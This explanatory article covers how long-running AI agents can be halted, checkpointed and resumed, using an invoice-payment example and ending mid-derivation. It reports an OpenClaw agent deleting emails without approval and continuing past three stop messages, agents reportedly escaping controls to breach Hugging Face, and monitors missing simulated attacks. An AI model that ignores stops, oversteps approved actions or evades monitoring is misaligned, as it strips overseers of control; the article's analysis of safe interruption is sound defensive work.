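# Interruptibility of AI agents running long, multi-step tasks

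## What does it mean to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task?

An AI system is interruptible if people can halt it while it is working. Interruptibility is close to trivial for a chatbot, because a user who dislikes where an answer is going can close the window and lose only a few seconds of computing. An AI agent is harder to halt well. An agent is a language model, or another learned policy (a trained rule for choosing actions), that acts repeatedly through tools to complete a task. Some agents work for hours, changing files, sending messages and moving money. Halting one partway through leaves some of the work finished, some not begun and possibly one piece half done.

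### How an agent runs

A request to a model is stateless when it contains everything the model needs and the model keeps nothing afterwards. A single question to a chatbot works this way. An agent can also use stateless calls, even though it carries state from one action to the next, meaning a record of what it has done and the changes it has made. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this, and agents in general use the same basic loop.

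A layer of ordinary software, called the harness, surrounds the model. It combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a text called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command for the computer's shell. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. Each cycle, consisting of a model output and the tool calls in it, is one step. The steps repeat until the model returns a message with no tool call.

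The model works only from this growing text, which Codex resends with every call. The text must fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use up the window. Codex avoids this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Several hours into a task, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed version of the earlier steps.

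Stopping the model is easy because nothing in it runs between calls. A halt puts the state around the model at risk: the history in the harness, the files the tools have changed, and whatever the agent has done in other people's systems. Restarting the agent does not undo external effects, which are changes outside the agent's own system, such as a payment or an email.

### Four hundred invoices

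Suppose a company gives an agent 400 supplier invoices to pay. The agent processes 40 an hour, so the run should take ten hours. It reads each invoice, checks it against the purchase order, pays it through the bank and enters the payment in the company's ledger. If each action takes one step, the run has 1,600 steps.

The halt comes in the sixth hour, on invoice 217. The payment has gone out, and the agent has not yet entered it. At that moment:

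- The bank has a record of 217 payments.
- The ledger has 216 entries.
- The history in the harness contains the tool call that paid invoice 217, and contains the bank's confirmation only if that came back before the halt.
- The agent has not touched the other 183 invoices.

If the interruption had come one step later, the bank and the ledger would have agreed. The timing is unlucky but not especially unlikely, because each invoice takes four steps, and after one of them the money has left the account but the ledger doesn't show it.

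### Ways of halting, and reasons for it

A forced stop halts the run from outside the model, when the harness stops making calls or an operator kills the process, and needs no cooperation from the agent. A stop request is a message telling the agent to halt. It goes into the history like any other text, and it works only if the model responds by winding up instead of producing more tool calls for the task. Language models in experiments have not always done so. An agent that does comply, though, can use its last step to finish what it was doing. A forced stop at the wrong moment leaves invoice 217 out of the ledger, whereas a compliant agent asked to stop at that moment can make the entry first.

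A halt can also be partial. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (Shavit et al., 2023) suggests that users should be able to stop one category of actions, for example by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials, as well as stop the agent entirely. In the invoice run, revoking those credentials would stop all further payments but still let the agent bring the ledger up to date.

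What has to happen next depends on the reason for the halt. In a final shutdown, the run will not continue, perhaps because the agent is malfunctioning. A clerk takes over the 183 remaining invoices and needs to know about number 217. In a pause, the agent is to resume later. For example, the finance director may want to review the payments so far before any more go out. A correction changes the instructions and lets the agent carry on. If the director decides that payments above €10,000 now need approval, the new rule clearly covers the remaining invoices, but somebody has to decide whether it also applies to payments already made, and the old rule is still in the agent's history. Finally, the operator of the machines may remove the run to free them for another job. The removal is not a response to anything the agent did, the model may get no message, and the run may later start again on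 a different machine.

When people interrupt an agent themselves, they most often do so to correct it or give it missing information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 5% the user was changing the requirements. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. A model classified the interruptions, and people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, so the shares might be quite different for other work, such as accounting. The sample covers only interruptions by users, so it excludes evictions by an operator.

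### Four demands

An interruptible agent should stop promptly, leave nothing dangerous half done, be able to continue later, and not resist being stopped. A system can do well on some of these requirements and badly on others.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who shuts down an agent while it is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations. The agent stops immediately, but two people now expect a meeting that nobody is organising. They propose that an agent should always prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that would warn the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. They concede that fallbacks get harder to maintain as the sequence of actions grows more complex, and that in some cases the cleanup might itself require an agent.

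A system can also be safe to halt but unable to resume its work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in the first version of the company's hosted service for long-running agents. Engineers had put the harness, the agent's working environment and the log of events into a single container, an isolated compartment on a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. If the agent had only been reading and drafting, the user lost hours of work but nothing else. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, so that a new harness can fetch it and carry on from the last event. The log serves as a checkpoint, a saved copy of some or all of the agent's state from which it can later continue.

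Good checkpoints do not guarantee a prompt stop. A harness might save everything after each batch of 40 invoices and stop only at those points, so that the bank and ledger always agree when it stops and resuming is simple. But if the company orders a halt at invoice 217 because a fraudster has altered suppliers' bank details, the run continues through invoice 240 and sends 23 more payments. Being able to resume also does not make the pause safe. If the run stops after paying invoice 217 but before updating the ledger, its history may be preserved, but a clerk who checks the ledger during the pause will think that invoice is unpaid and may pay it again by hand.

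An agent that stops all activity as soon as it is asked shows no resistance, but it too leaves the ledger one entry short. Willing agents can also cope badly with what follows an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests how agents handle a user's message in the middle of a long web task, using three kinds of interruption across five domains. The agent has to take the message into account on sites that its earlier actions have already changed. Powerful language models still had difficulty doing this effectively and efficiently. Their difficulty shows a lack of competence, and it is little evidence of whether the same agents would try to avoid being stopped.

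A forced stop can work on an agent that would have ignored a request to stop, and an operator who only uses forced stops would not find out that the agent ignores requests. This matters because the stopping mechanism is itself software, and an agent with broad access to the machine it runs on may be able to reach it. Shavit and colleagues therefore hold that an agent should not be able to block or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down, and that the user should be able to stop any other agents it has started.

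An agent that stops promptly may leave work half-finished, and it is hard to say in general how much it should finish first. Entering payment 217 takes one step, and almost anyone would want the agent to do it. Completing the whole batch to avoid leaving it part-paid would take another four and a half hours and would amount to ignoring the halt. For the first minute or so, the two look much the same to an observer. Stopping can also do more harm than continuing; Shavit and colleagues mention a faulty agent that is nonetheless helping in a life-threatening emergency.

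### Longer tasks and longer runs

These problems were smaller when agents could manage only short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this change with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly by paying people to do them, and then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by that December METR estimated it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Before its latest update, METR's chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The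 update came in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In May 2026 METR still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added far longer tasks, as Newsroom America reports, and found models weaker on tasks that call for judgment. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in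 either direction.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long an agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a job as long if it splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, the invoice run is a short task done 400 times, and it takes ten hours only because there are so many invoices. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An accountant could reconstruct the state of an interrupted invoice run from the bank statement and the ledger, but interrupting the debugging could lose a half-formed understanding of a bug that may exist only in the agent's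 history and notes.

Actual running times are mostly far shorter than the horizons. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Those figures come from interactive sessions, with a person available. Anthropic has also described three agents, one planning, one building and one evaluating, that produced whole applications in autonomous sessions lasting several hours.

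Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic reports that newer users turn this off in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, users now rely on interruption for some of the control that approval used to give them. For most agents, a badly timed interruption may still do little harm, since only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents on Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible. The risk is greater in the invoice run, where one step in four sends money out of the company.

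## How does a stop reach a running agent?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent was OpenClaw, a program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. It had followed the same instruction on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting emails. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshots. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent went on issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows Yue telling the agent afterwards that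 it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent deleted the entire inbox. The screenshots show a narrower command, to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue blamed compaction, saying that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it and that the condensed history no longer contained the instruction to wait for approval. That would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued through three messages telling it to stop.

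The model may have read those messages and carried on, or the harness may have delivered them late. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a run when the user sends one as a message on its own. The harness acts on them itself, so they are forced stops, although they look like requests to the user. All three of Yue's messages are now on the list. At least two were added recently, as the notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as additions (OpenClaw, 2026). The version number matches the date of the day after Yue's post, though the notes do not mention her case. If she was running an earlier version, the harness probably treated those two messages as ordinary conversation and left the response to the model.

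### From the chat window to the power supply

An operator can stop an agent at several points. In the invoice run, the agent handles 40 invoices an hour in four steps each, so a step takes about 22 seconds on average. The table shows what each kind of stop does if the operator issues it while the agent is paying invoice 217.

| Kind of stop | How fast it acts | What it may leave half done | Does it need the model to cooperate? |
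|---|---|---|---|
| Stop request | The model sees it after the current step, within about 22 seconds, and may or may not act on it | Nothing, if the agent enters the payment in the ledger before stopping | Yes |
| Cancellation at the next step boundary | When the current step ends | A confirmed payment that is missing from the ledger | No |
| Ending the process | At once | A payment request with no recorded answer | No |
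| Revoking credentials | At the next request the bank checks, or when the agent's access expires | A payment missing from the ledger, if the agent loses access to that too | No, but the agent keeps running |
| Cutting network or power | At once, on that machine | A payment request with no recorded answer, and after a power cut perhaps a damaged file | No |

How soon the model sees a stop request depends on the harness. By default, OpenClaw adds a new message to the run at the next call to the model. Users can also set it to hold messages until the run ends, or to abort the run and start another whenever a message arrives. If the invoice agent's harness held messages until the end, and a finance director wrote "pay nothing above €10,000" in the sixth hour, the agent would not see the message until the run ended after the tenth. A request is also only text, so someone else could forge it unless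 the operator can sign requests.

When a harness cancels at a step boundary, it lets the current tool calls finish, records the results and does not call the model again. The history is then complete, though the work on invoice 217 may be unfinished. This method's weakness is that a step can be very long. If an agent writes a script to pay all the remaining invoices and runs it as one command, all 183 payments happen in a single step. Yue's agent may have done something similar, since one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

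Some harnesses can stop a command partway through. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* says that pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. This does little harm if the agent was running a test. If it was making a payment, the harness has sent a request and then stopped waiting for the answer. The bank may have paid, refused or never received the request, and the agent's history looks the same in each case. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents and records each external action before sending it. If a crash interrupts the action, the software marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat it.

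Ending the process also shuts down the harness. On most servers the operator can send a terminate signal, which a program can catch and use to save its work, or a kill signal, which it cannot catch. Anything the harness held only in memory is lost. Killing the processes worked for Yue when her messages had not, because the operating system acts on the signal without any input from the model. But the signal has no effect beyond the machine, so if the payment request has already gone out, the bank will still process it.

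Revoking credentials leaves the agent running but takes away its access. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

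How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the service that accepts the credential. A bank that checks the credential on every request will refuse the next payment. Some services issue an access token that lasts for, say, an hour and accept it until it expires, which could allow 40 more payments in the invoice run. When a payment is refused, the agent sees only an error message. Nobody has told it to stop, so it may try again or look for another way to pay. The operator therefore has to revoke every credential that can move money, including any the agent has copied or passed on.

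Cutting the network keeps the invoice agent from reaching the bank, and from reaching its model if the model runs on another company's servers. A script already running on the local machine can keep changing local files until the machine's power is cut. Neither method is much use against an agent whose parts run in different places, and Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch shuts them down. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building a switch into the chips, which would need a valid authorisation to run. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Even a hardened version would be for governments and chipmakers to use, and would be of little help to a company that needs to stop its invoice agent.

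### Stopping fast and stopping safely

Makers of industrial machinery also have to choose between stopping fast and stopping in good order. The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to the company's robots:

- A category 0 stop removes the power immediately.
- A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
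- A category 2 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power at once is not always the safest choice. *What's the difference between emergency stop and emergency switching off?*, by the electrical equipment maker Eaton, explains that after a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, the motor comes to rest in an uncontrolled way or a mechanical brake slows it. After a category 2 stop, a machine still has power and could move again, so Eaton rules that category out for switching off in dangerous situations. According to a summary by Schneider Electric, another manufacturer, the choice of category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

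Killing the invoice agent's process during a payment is a category 0 stop. The payment may or may not have gone through, so someone will have to check with the bank.

For a category 1 stop, the harness would refuse any new payment, allow a grace period, and then kill the process whether or not the agent had finished. The grace period has to be long enough for the run to reach a safe state, meaning one in which it can be left for a while without further harm. The invoice agent is in a safe state while it reads or checks an invoice. It leaves that state when it sends a payment and returns to it when it has made the ledger entry. If the stop arrives just as a payment begins, the agent needs two more steps, or about 45 seconds, so a minute would usually be enough. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of servers, similarly sends a terminate signal, waits, and then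 kills whatever is left. Its default wait of 30 seconds would sometimes be too short for the invoice run.

Unlike a robot's controller, which slows the arm by following a fixed program, an agent's model may do something unexpected during its grace period. The deadline limits how long this can last, and the block on payments limits the damage. A company can also have the harness, rather than the model, make the ledger entry when the bank's confirmation arrives. This is practical for invoices because the cleanup is the same every time. It would be much harder for an agent halfway through rewriting a program.

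A category 2 stop would suit a finance director who wants to review the payments so far. The harness stops calling the model but keeps the process, open files and bank login, so the run can continue within seconds. It would be the wrong choice if a fraudster had altered suppliers' bank details, because any part of the run the harness failed to stop would still have a working login. In that case, the company could revoke bank access at once and leave the ledger open for another minute.

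### What keeps running

So far the invoice run has been a single process. Suppose instead that the agent had divided the invoices among four sub-agents, which it starts and directs. Killing the first agent's process might leave all four sub-agents still paying invoices.

Products differ in how much a single stop cancels. In OpenClaw, stopping a parent run also cancels its sub-agents and any that they have started, and keeps queued ones from starting. Sending /stop in the chat also clears the session's queues, according to OpenClaw. Claude Code has a separate key combination for killing background sub-agents, which the user has to press twice within three seconds. A user who knows only the Escape key could easily believe that everything had stopped while background sub-agents were still running.

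A tool call can also start a background job, a program that keeps running after the call has returned. The harness treats the step as finished, so cancelling at the step boundary does not affect the job. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to end such a job by asking the agent to run a kill command. This makes the user dependent on the agent's cooperation again, which is a problem if the agent has just ignored three messages. Unlike OpenClaw's /stop, the /stop command in Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, kills all running background processes, according to the company's *Slash Commands Reference*.

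Tool calls may also be waiting in a queue, because a model can output several at once. If it has output ten payment calls and the harness has sent one, a proper stop has to discard the other nine. OpenClaw's version 2026.2.14 changed its session reset command so that it first aborts active runs and clears queued work. The command now also returns an error if the run does not stop in time (OpenClaw, 2026). Without that check, the operator would know only that the harness had sent a stop signal, not whether the agent had stopped.

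A stopped agent can also start again. Much server software automatically restarts a program that exits unexpectedly, and it may treat a kill as a crash. If the company has scheduled the invoice run for every morning, the run will begin again the next day unless somebody cancels the schedule. Cloudflare, which hosts software for other companies, provides a command that forcefully stops a sub-agent at once, but the sub-agent restarts with its stored data intact the next time its parent agent calls it. If the parent is still working, that could be seconds later.

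Restoring an agent from a checkpoint could bring back permissions that the operator has since revoked. Zhang's system prevents this by letting revocations override whatever the checkpoint contains.

The order of steps therefore matters, because if the operator kills the four sub-agents first, the parent may start four more. It is safer to first switch off the schedule and automatic restarts and block new payments, then stop the parent together with everything it has started. The bank's list of payments is better evidence that the stop worked than a message from the harness.

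### Who notices, and who steps in

A person or a program first has to notice that the agent needs stopping. OpenAI overhauled its procedure after AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough in that case, but the invoice agent makes 20 payments in that time.

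OpenAI wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems. That would remove the half-hour delay but make the monitor's mistakes more harmful, and the available figures for monitors are not reassuring. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Across ten trials, it missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

Most users can stop an agent only in the ways its maker has provided. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously but had no documented way to pause or stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, so a company with one faulty invoice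 run might have to halt everything else as well. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene during a run. On six business platforms, events such as a new email can start an agent without human involvement, so the person who should stop it may not know it has started. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so their count could include documented controls that work badly and miss working ones that are undocumented.

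The best data on how often people interrupt agents come from Claude Code, where experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, while the news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the relative increase is large but experienced users still let about nine in ten turns run uninterrupted. Many turns are also too short to offer much chance to interrupt.

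People seem to be less involved in the harder work. In other companies' software that calls its models, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have had less to correct.

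Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On harder tasks, it does this more often than users interrupt it. These pauses help when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has lost an instruction in compaction, as Yue's apparently had, may not be unsure. Anthropic's figures do not show how many interruptions came too late.

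### The duty to provide a stop

The European Union will legally require some AI systems to have a working stop. Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people responsible must be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to implement.

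The mention of a safe state makes this requirement closer to a category 1 stop than to cutting the power. An invoice agent that halted with a payment missing from the ledger would arguably not be in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and does not mention sub-agents or background jobs, but a system whose sub-agents are still making payments has not really halted.

The duty does not apply yet. Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025,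 updated October 2026).

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, so providers do not yet have a harmonised standard for what counts as a safe halt. The rules for machinery are far more concrete. Eaton describes an EU directive that requires emergency stop devices on machines, and standards that require the button to be red and any background behind it to be yellow.

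The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but probably not paying a company's suppliers. If so, Article 14 would not require the company in the example to have a stop button for its invoice agent, even after December 2027.

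## What has to be saved, and how often?

A company that halts its invoice agent in the sixth hour will usually still want the other 183 invoices paid. To finish them, the agent has to resume from whatever it or the harness saved before the halt. A forced stop leaves no time to save more, so the saving has to happen during the run, while nothing seems wrong. Each save takes time, but more work is lost in a halt if the harness saves less often.

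### What an agent's state consists of

The invoice agent has at least seven kinds of state outside the model that need saving. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't need saving because they stay the same throughout the run.

| State | In the invoice run | If it is missing after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The messages, tool calls and results so far, including the bank's confirmations | The agent does not know which invoices it has paid |
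| Plan | Pay in order of due date, leaving three disputed invoices until last | The agent may pay the disputed invoices straight away |
| Memory | A note that one supplier bills in dollars | The agent has to find this out again, perhaps by making the same mistake |
| Files | Downloaded invoices and a half-written list of discrepancies | The agent has to download the invoices and start the list again |
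| Running processes | A browser logged in to the bank | The agent has to log in again, which may need a person |
| Permissions | The finance director's approval of one payment above €10,000 | The agent has to ask again |
| Pending tool calls | Payment 217, sent but not yet confirmed | The agent does not know that it should check with the bank |

The state that has to be saved is usually spread across several places. The harness holds the conversation, the files are on a disk, the processes exist only in a machine's memory, and a separate service may hold the permissions. In its hosted service, Anthropic keeps the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. Anthropic did this to keep malicious text from tricking the agent into revealing them, but as a result, a copy of the sandbox does not contain the credentials.

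Compaction complicates saving the conversation because it discards details, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a later step will need. If a harness saves only the condensed history, it can't recover the discarded details. Anthropic's event log keeps them, so the harness can fetch them again.

### Three recovery boundaries

Few systems save everything in the table. A checkpoint's recovery boundary separates the state it restores from the state it leaves as it is. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and found three kinds of boundary. Some systems save only the state of the framework, the software that organises the agent's work. Others save the files in the agent's workspace, and others save a whole operating system or virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one).

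LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves its own state. A developer describes the agent's work as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a model call or a tool call. LangGraph runs the nodes that are due, saves a snapshot and moves on to the next ones. The snapshot contains the messages, the intermediate results and the nodes still to run, and LangGraph can store it in an ordinary database. To resume, LangGraph loads the latest snapshot, or an earlier one that the developer chooses, and runs every later node again. LangGraph does not save files or running processes. If the company kills the invoice agent while it is waiting for the bank's answer on invoice 217, the latest snapshot was saved before the payment, and resuming may pay the supplier twice.

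Cline, a coding agent that works inside a program editor, saves a snapshot of all the project's files after each file change or terminal command. It keeps the snapshots in its own hidden repository, using the version-control program Git, and links each one to the matching point in the task's history. The user can later restore the files, the history or both. The snapshots don't include files elsewhere on the computer or servers that the agent started.

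E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, can save a whole virtual machine, but only when the developer's program requests a snapshot. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, copies its files and memory, including any running processes, and then resumes it. To restore the snapshot, E2B creates a new sandbox from the copy. The copy includes the conversation only if the harness runs inside the sandbox.

Wu and colleagues describe all three with one model, in which an agent system is a set of components, each with its own state, and a checkpoint is a copy of some of those components. Restoring the checkpoint returns the copied components to their earlier state. The other components stay as they are or start afresh, and the outside world doesn't change. Even a complete snapshot therefore restores only the agent system. If the company took one after five hours and restored it after the halt, the agent's records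 would show 200 payments and the bank's would show 217.

### Cheaper snapshots of a whole machine

Saving a whole machine covers the most state but takes the longest. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) ran E2B's software on their own server. Saving a snapshot took 1.07 seconds on average, and restoring one took 0.42 seconds. Saving after every 22-second step of the invoice run would make the run almost 5% longer.

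DeltaBox, Dong and colleagues' sandbox, copies only what has changed since the last save. In the programming tasks they studied, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox stores files as a stack of layers. To save them, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it for later changes, so it can go back by switching to the older stack. To save the contents of the process's memory, it duplicates the agent's process and freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until the running process changes part of it, so the duplicate takes up little space at first. DeltaBox also writes a copy to disk in the background.

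Dong and colleagues timed DeltaBox on searches in which an agent tries one approach to a bug, backs out and tries another. A save took 10.83 milliseconds on average and did not delay the agent, because it happened while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds from the frozen duplicate, or 9.29 from the disk copy if DeltaBox had discarded the duplicate. A run that is halted and moved to another machine can use only the disk copy, which has to be stored where the new machine can read it.

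DeltaBox does not undo changes in remote services. Planarian, introduced in *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tries to undo changes in some of them. It saves files and memory incrementally, much as DeltaBox does, and sends every call to a remote service through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service. When the agent changes a database, the proxy records the old contents of the affected rows. To return to a checkpoint, Planarian reverses the recorded changes, latest first, and then restores the files and processes.

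Guo and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a save after every tool call. Planarian, which saves incrementally, added 1% to the running time of system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On software build tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. The gap was larger still for big processes, and with 8 GB of memory in use, Planarian's incremental save was 74 times as fast as a full one.

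The remote part is much more limited. The prototype can reverse only database commands, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data in the meantime. The proxy refuses any request that it cannot make reversible. A company generally cannot reverse a payment to a supplier on its own, so a proxy that applied this rule to the invoice run would let the agent write to the ledger but refuse every payment.

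### Restoring the conversation and the files together

Cline lets users restore only the files or only the conversation history. An experiment in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) suggests that restoring one without the other can do more harm than not going back at all. The AgentRewind system saves the conversation and the workspace together before each decision the model makes. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier save. AgentRewind then restores both and adds a note by the agent on what it tried and why it failed.

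Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks using OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| What the agent could do after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Go back, with conversation, files and note | 87.8% |
| Go back, with the files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Go back, with the conversation left as it was | 65.9% |
| Go back, without the note | 51.2% |

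If the agent resumes with the old conversation and the new files, its history is missing changes that are already on the disk. With the new conversation and the old files, the history describes work that no longer exists. The second mismatch did less damage, perhaps because the agent could read about what had gone wrong.

These agents went back because they were stuck, not because someone had halted them, but an agent resumed after a halt faces the same mismatch if the harness restores only half of its state. The gain may be large partly because the AgentRewind team built the benchmark themselves, from engineering work in which many operations are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

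AgentRewind restores nothing outside the workspace. But it reads the results of earlier tool calls from its log instead of rerunning the calls, so rewinding does not in itself repeat their external effects.

### Notes and commits

A much simpler method is to have the agent write down its progress. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude for long scientific projects to have it keep a file with the current status, completed tasks and failed approaches. Without a record of the failures, a later session would try those approaches again. One sample entry lists an unsuitable equation solver and its replacement.

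Anthropic recommends that the agent save its files as a Git commit after every meaningful unit of work and push the commit to another server. A new session can then start by reading the notes, the test results and the list of commits, without a copy of the old conversation.

Some harnesses save state on a fixed schedule. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran for tens of hours. Even with compaction, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers reset it every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, and the next session continued from those files.

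Anthropic also used to rely on resets, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, and Anthropic dropped the resets from its harness for building applications. A harness with regular resets is easy to halt, since every session starts from notes. If newer models make resets unnecessary, developers will have less reason to keep the notes up to date, and might discover gaps in them only after a halt.

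People can also read notes, unlike a copy of a machine's memory. After a final shutdown, the clerk who takes over the invoices would learn more from "216 paid and entered, 217 sent, no confirmation yet" than from any snapshot. The main weakness of notes is that they contain only what the agent thought worth writing, up to its last entry. An agent that is forced to stop can't add a final one.

### How often to save

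Suppose that something halts the company's runs at random moments, once every eight hours on average. Suppose also that the agent saves nothing and starts again from the beginning after every halt, and ignore for now that it would repeat its payments. Let T be the length of the task and M the mean time between halts. The chance of getting through the whole task without a halt is e^(−T/M), which for a ten-hour run is 29%. The agent therefore needs e^(T/M) attempts on average, or about 3.5. The average attempt, counting the successful one, lasts M(1 − e^(−T/M)), or 5.7 hours. Multiplying the two gives the expected running time:

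M(e^(T/M) − 1)

This comes to about 20 hours for the ten-hour task. For a 27-hour task it is about 226 hours, because only about one attempt in 29 reaches the end.

Now suppose that the harness saves at regular intervals. Each save takes time C, and the agent works for time t between saves. Saving then adds C/t to the running time, as a share of the useful work. A halt comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys t/2 of work. Since halts come once every M, the lost work adds about t/(2M). The total overhead is:

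C/t + t/(2M)

A longer interval means less time spent saving but more work lost at each halt. The total is smallest where its derivative, −C/t² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives the best interval:

t = √(2CM)

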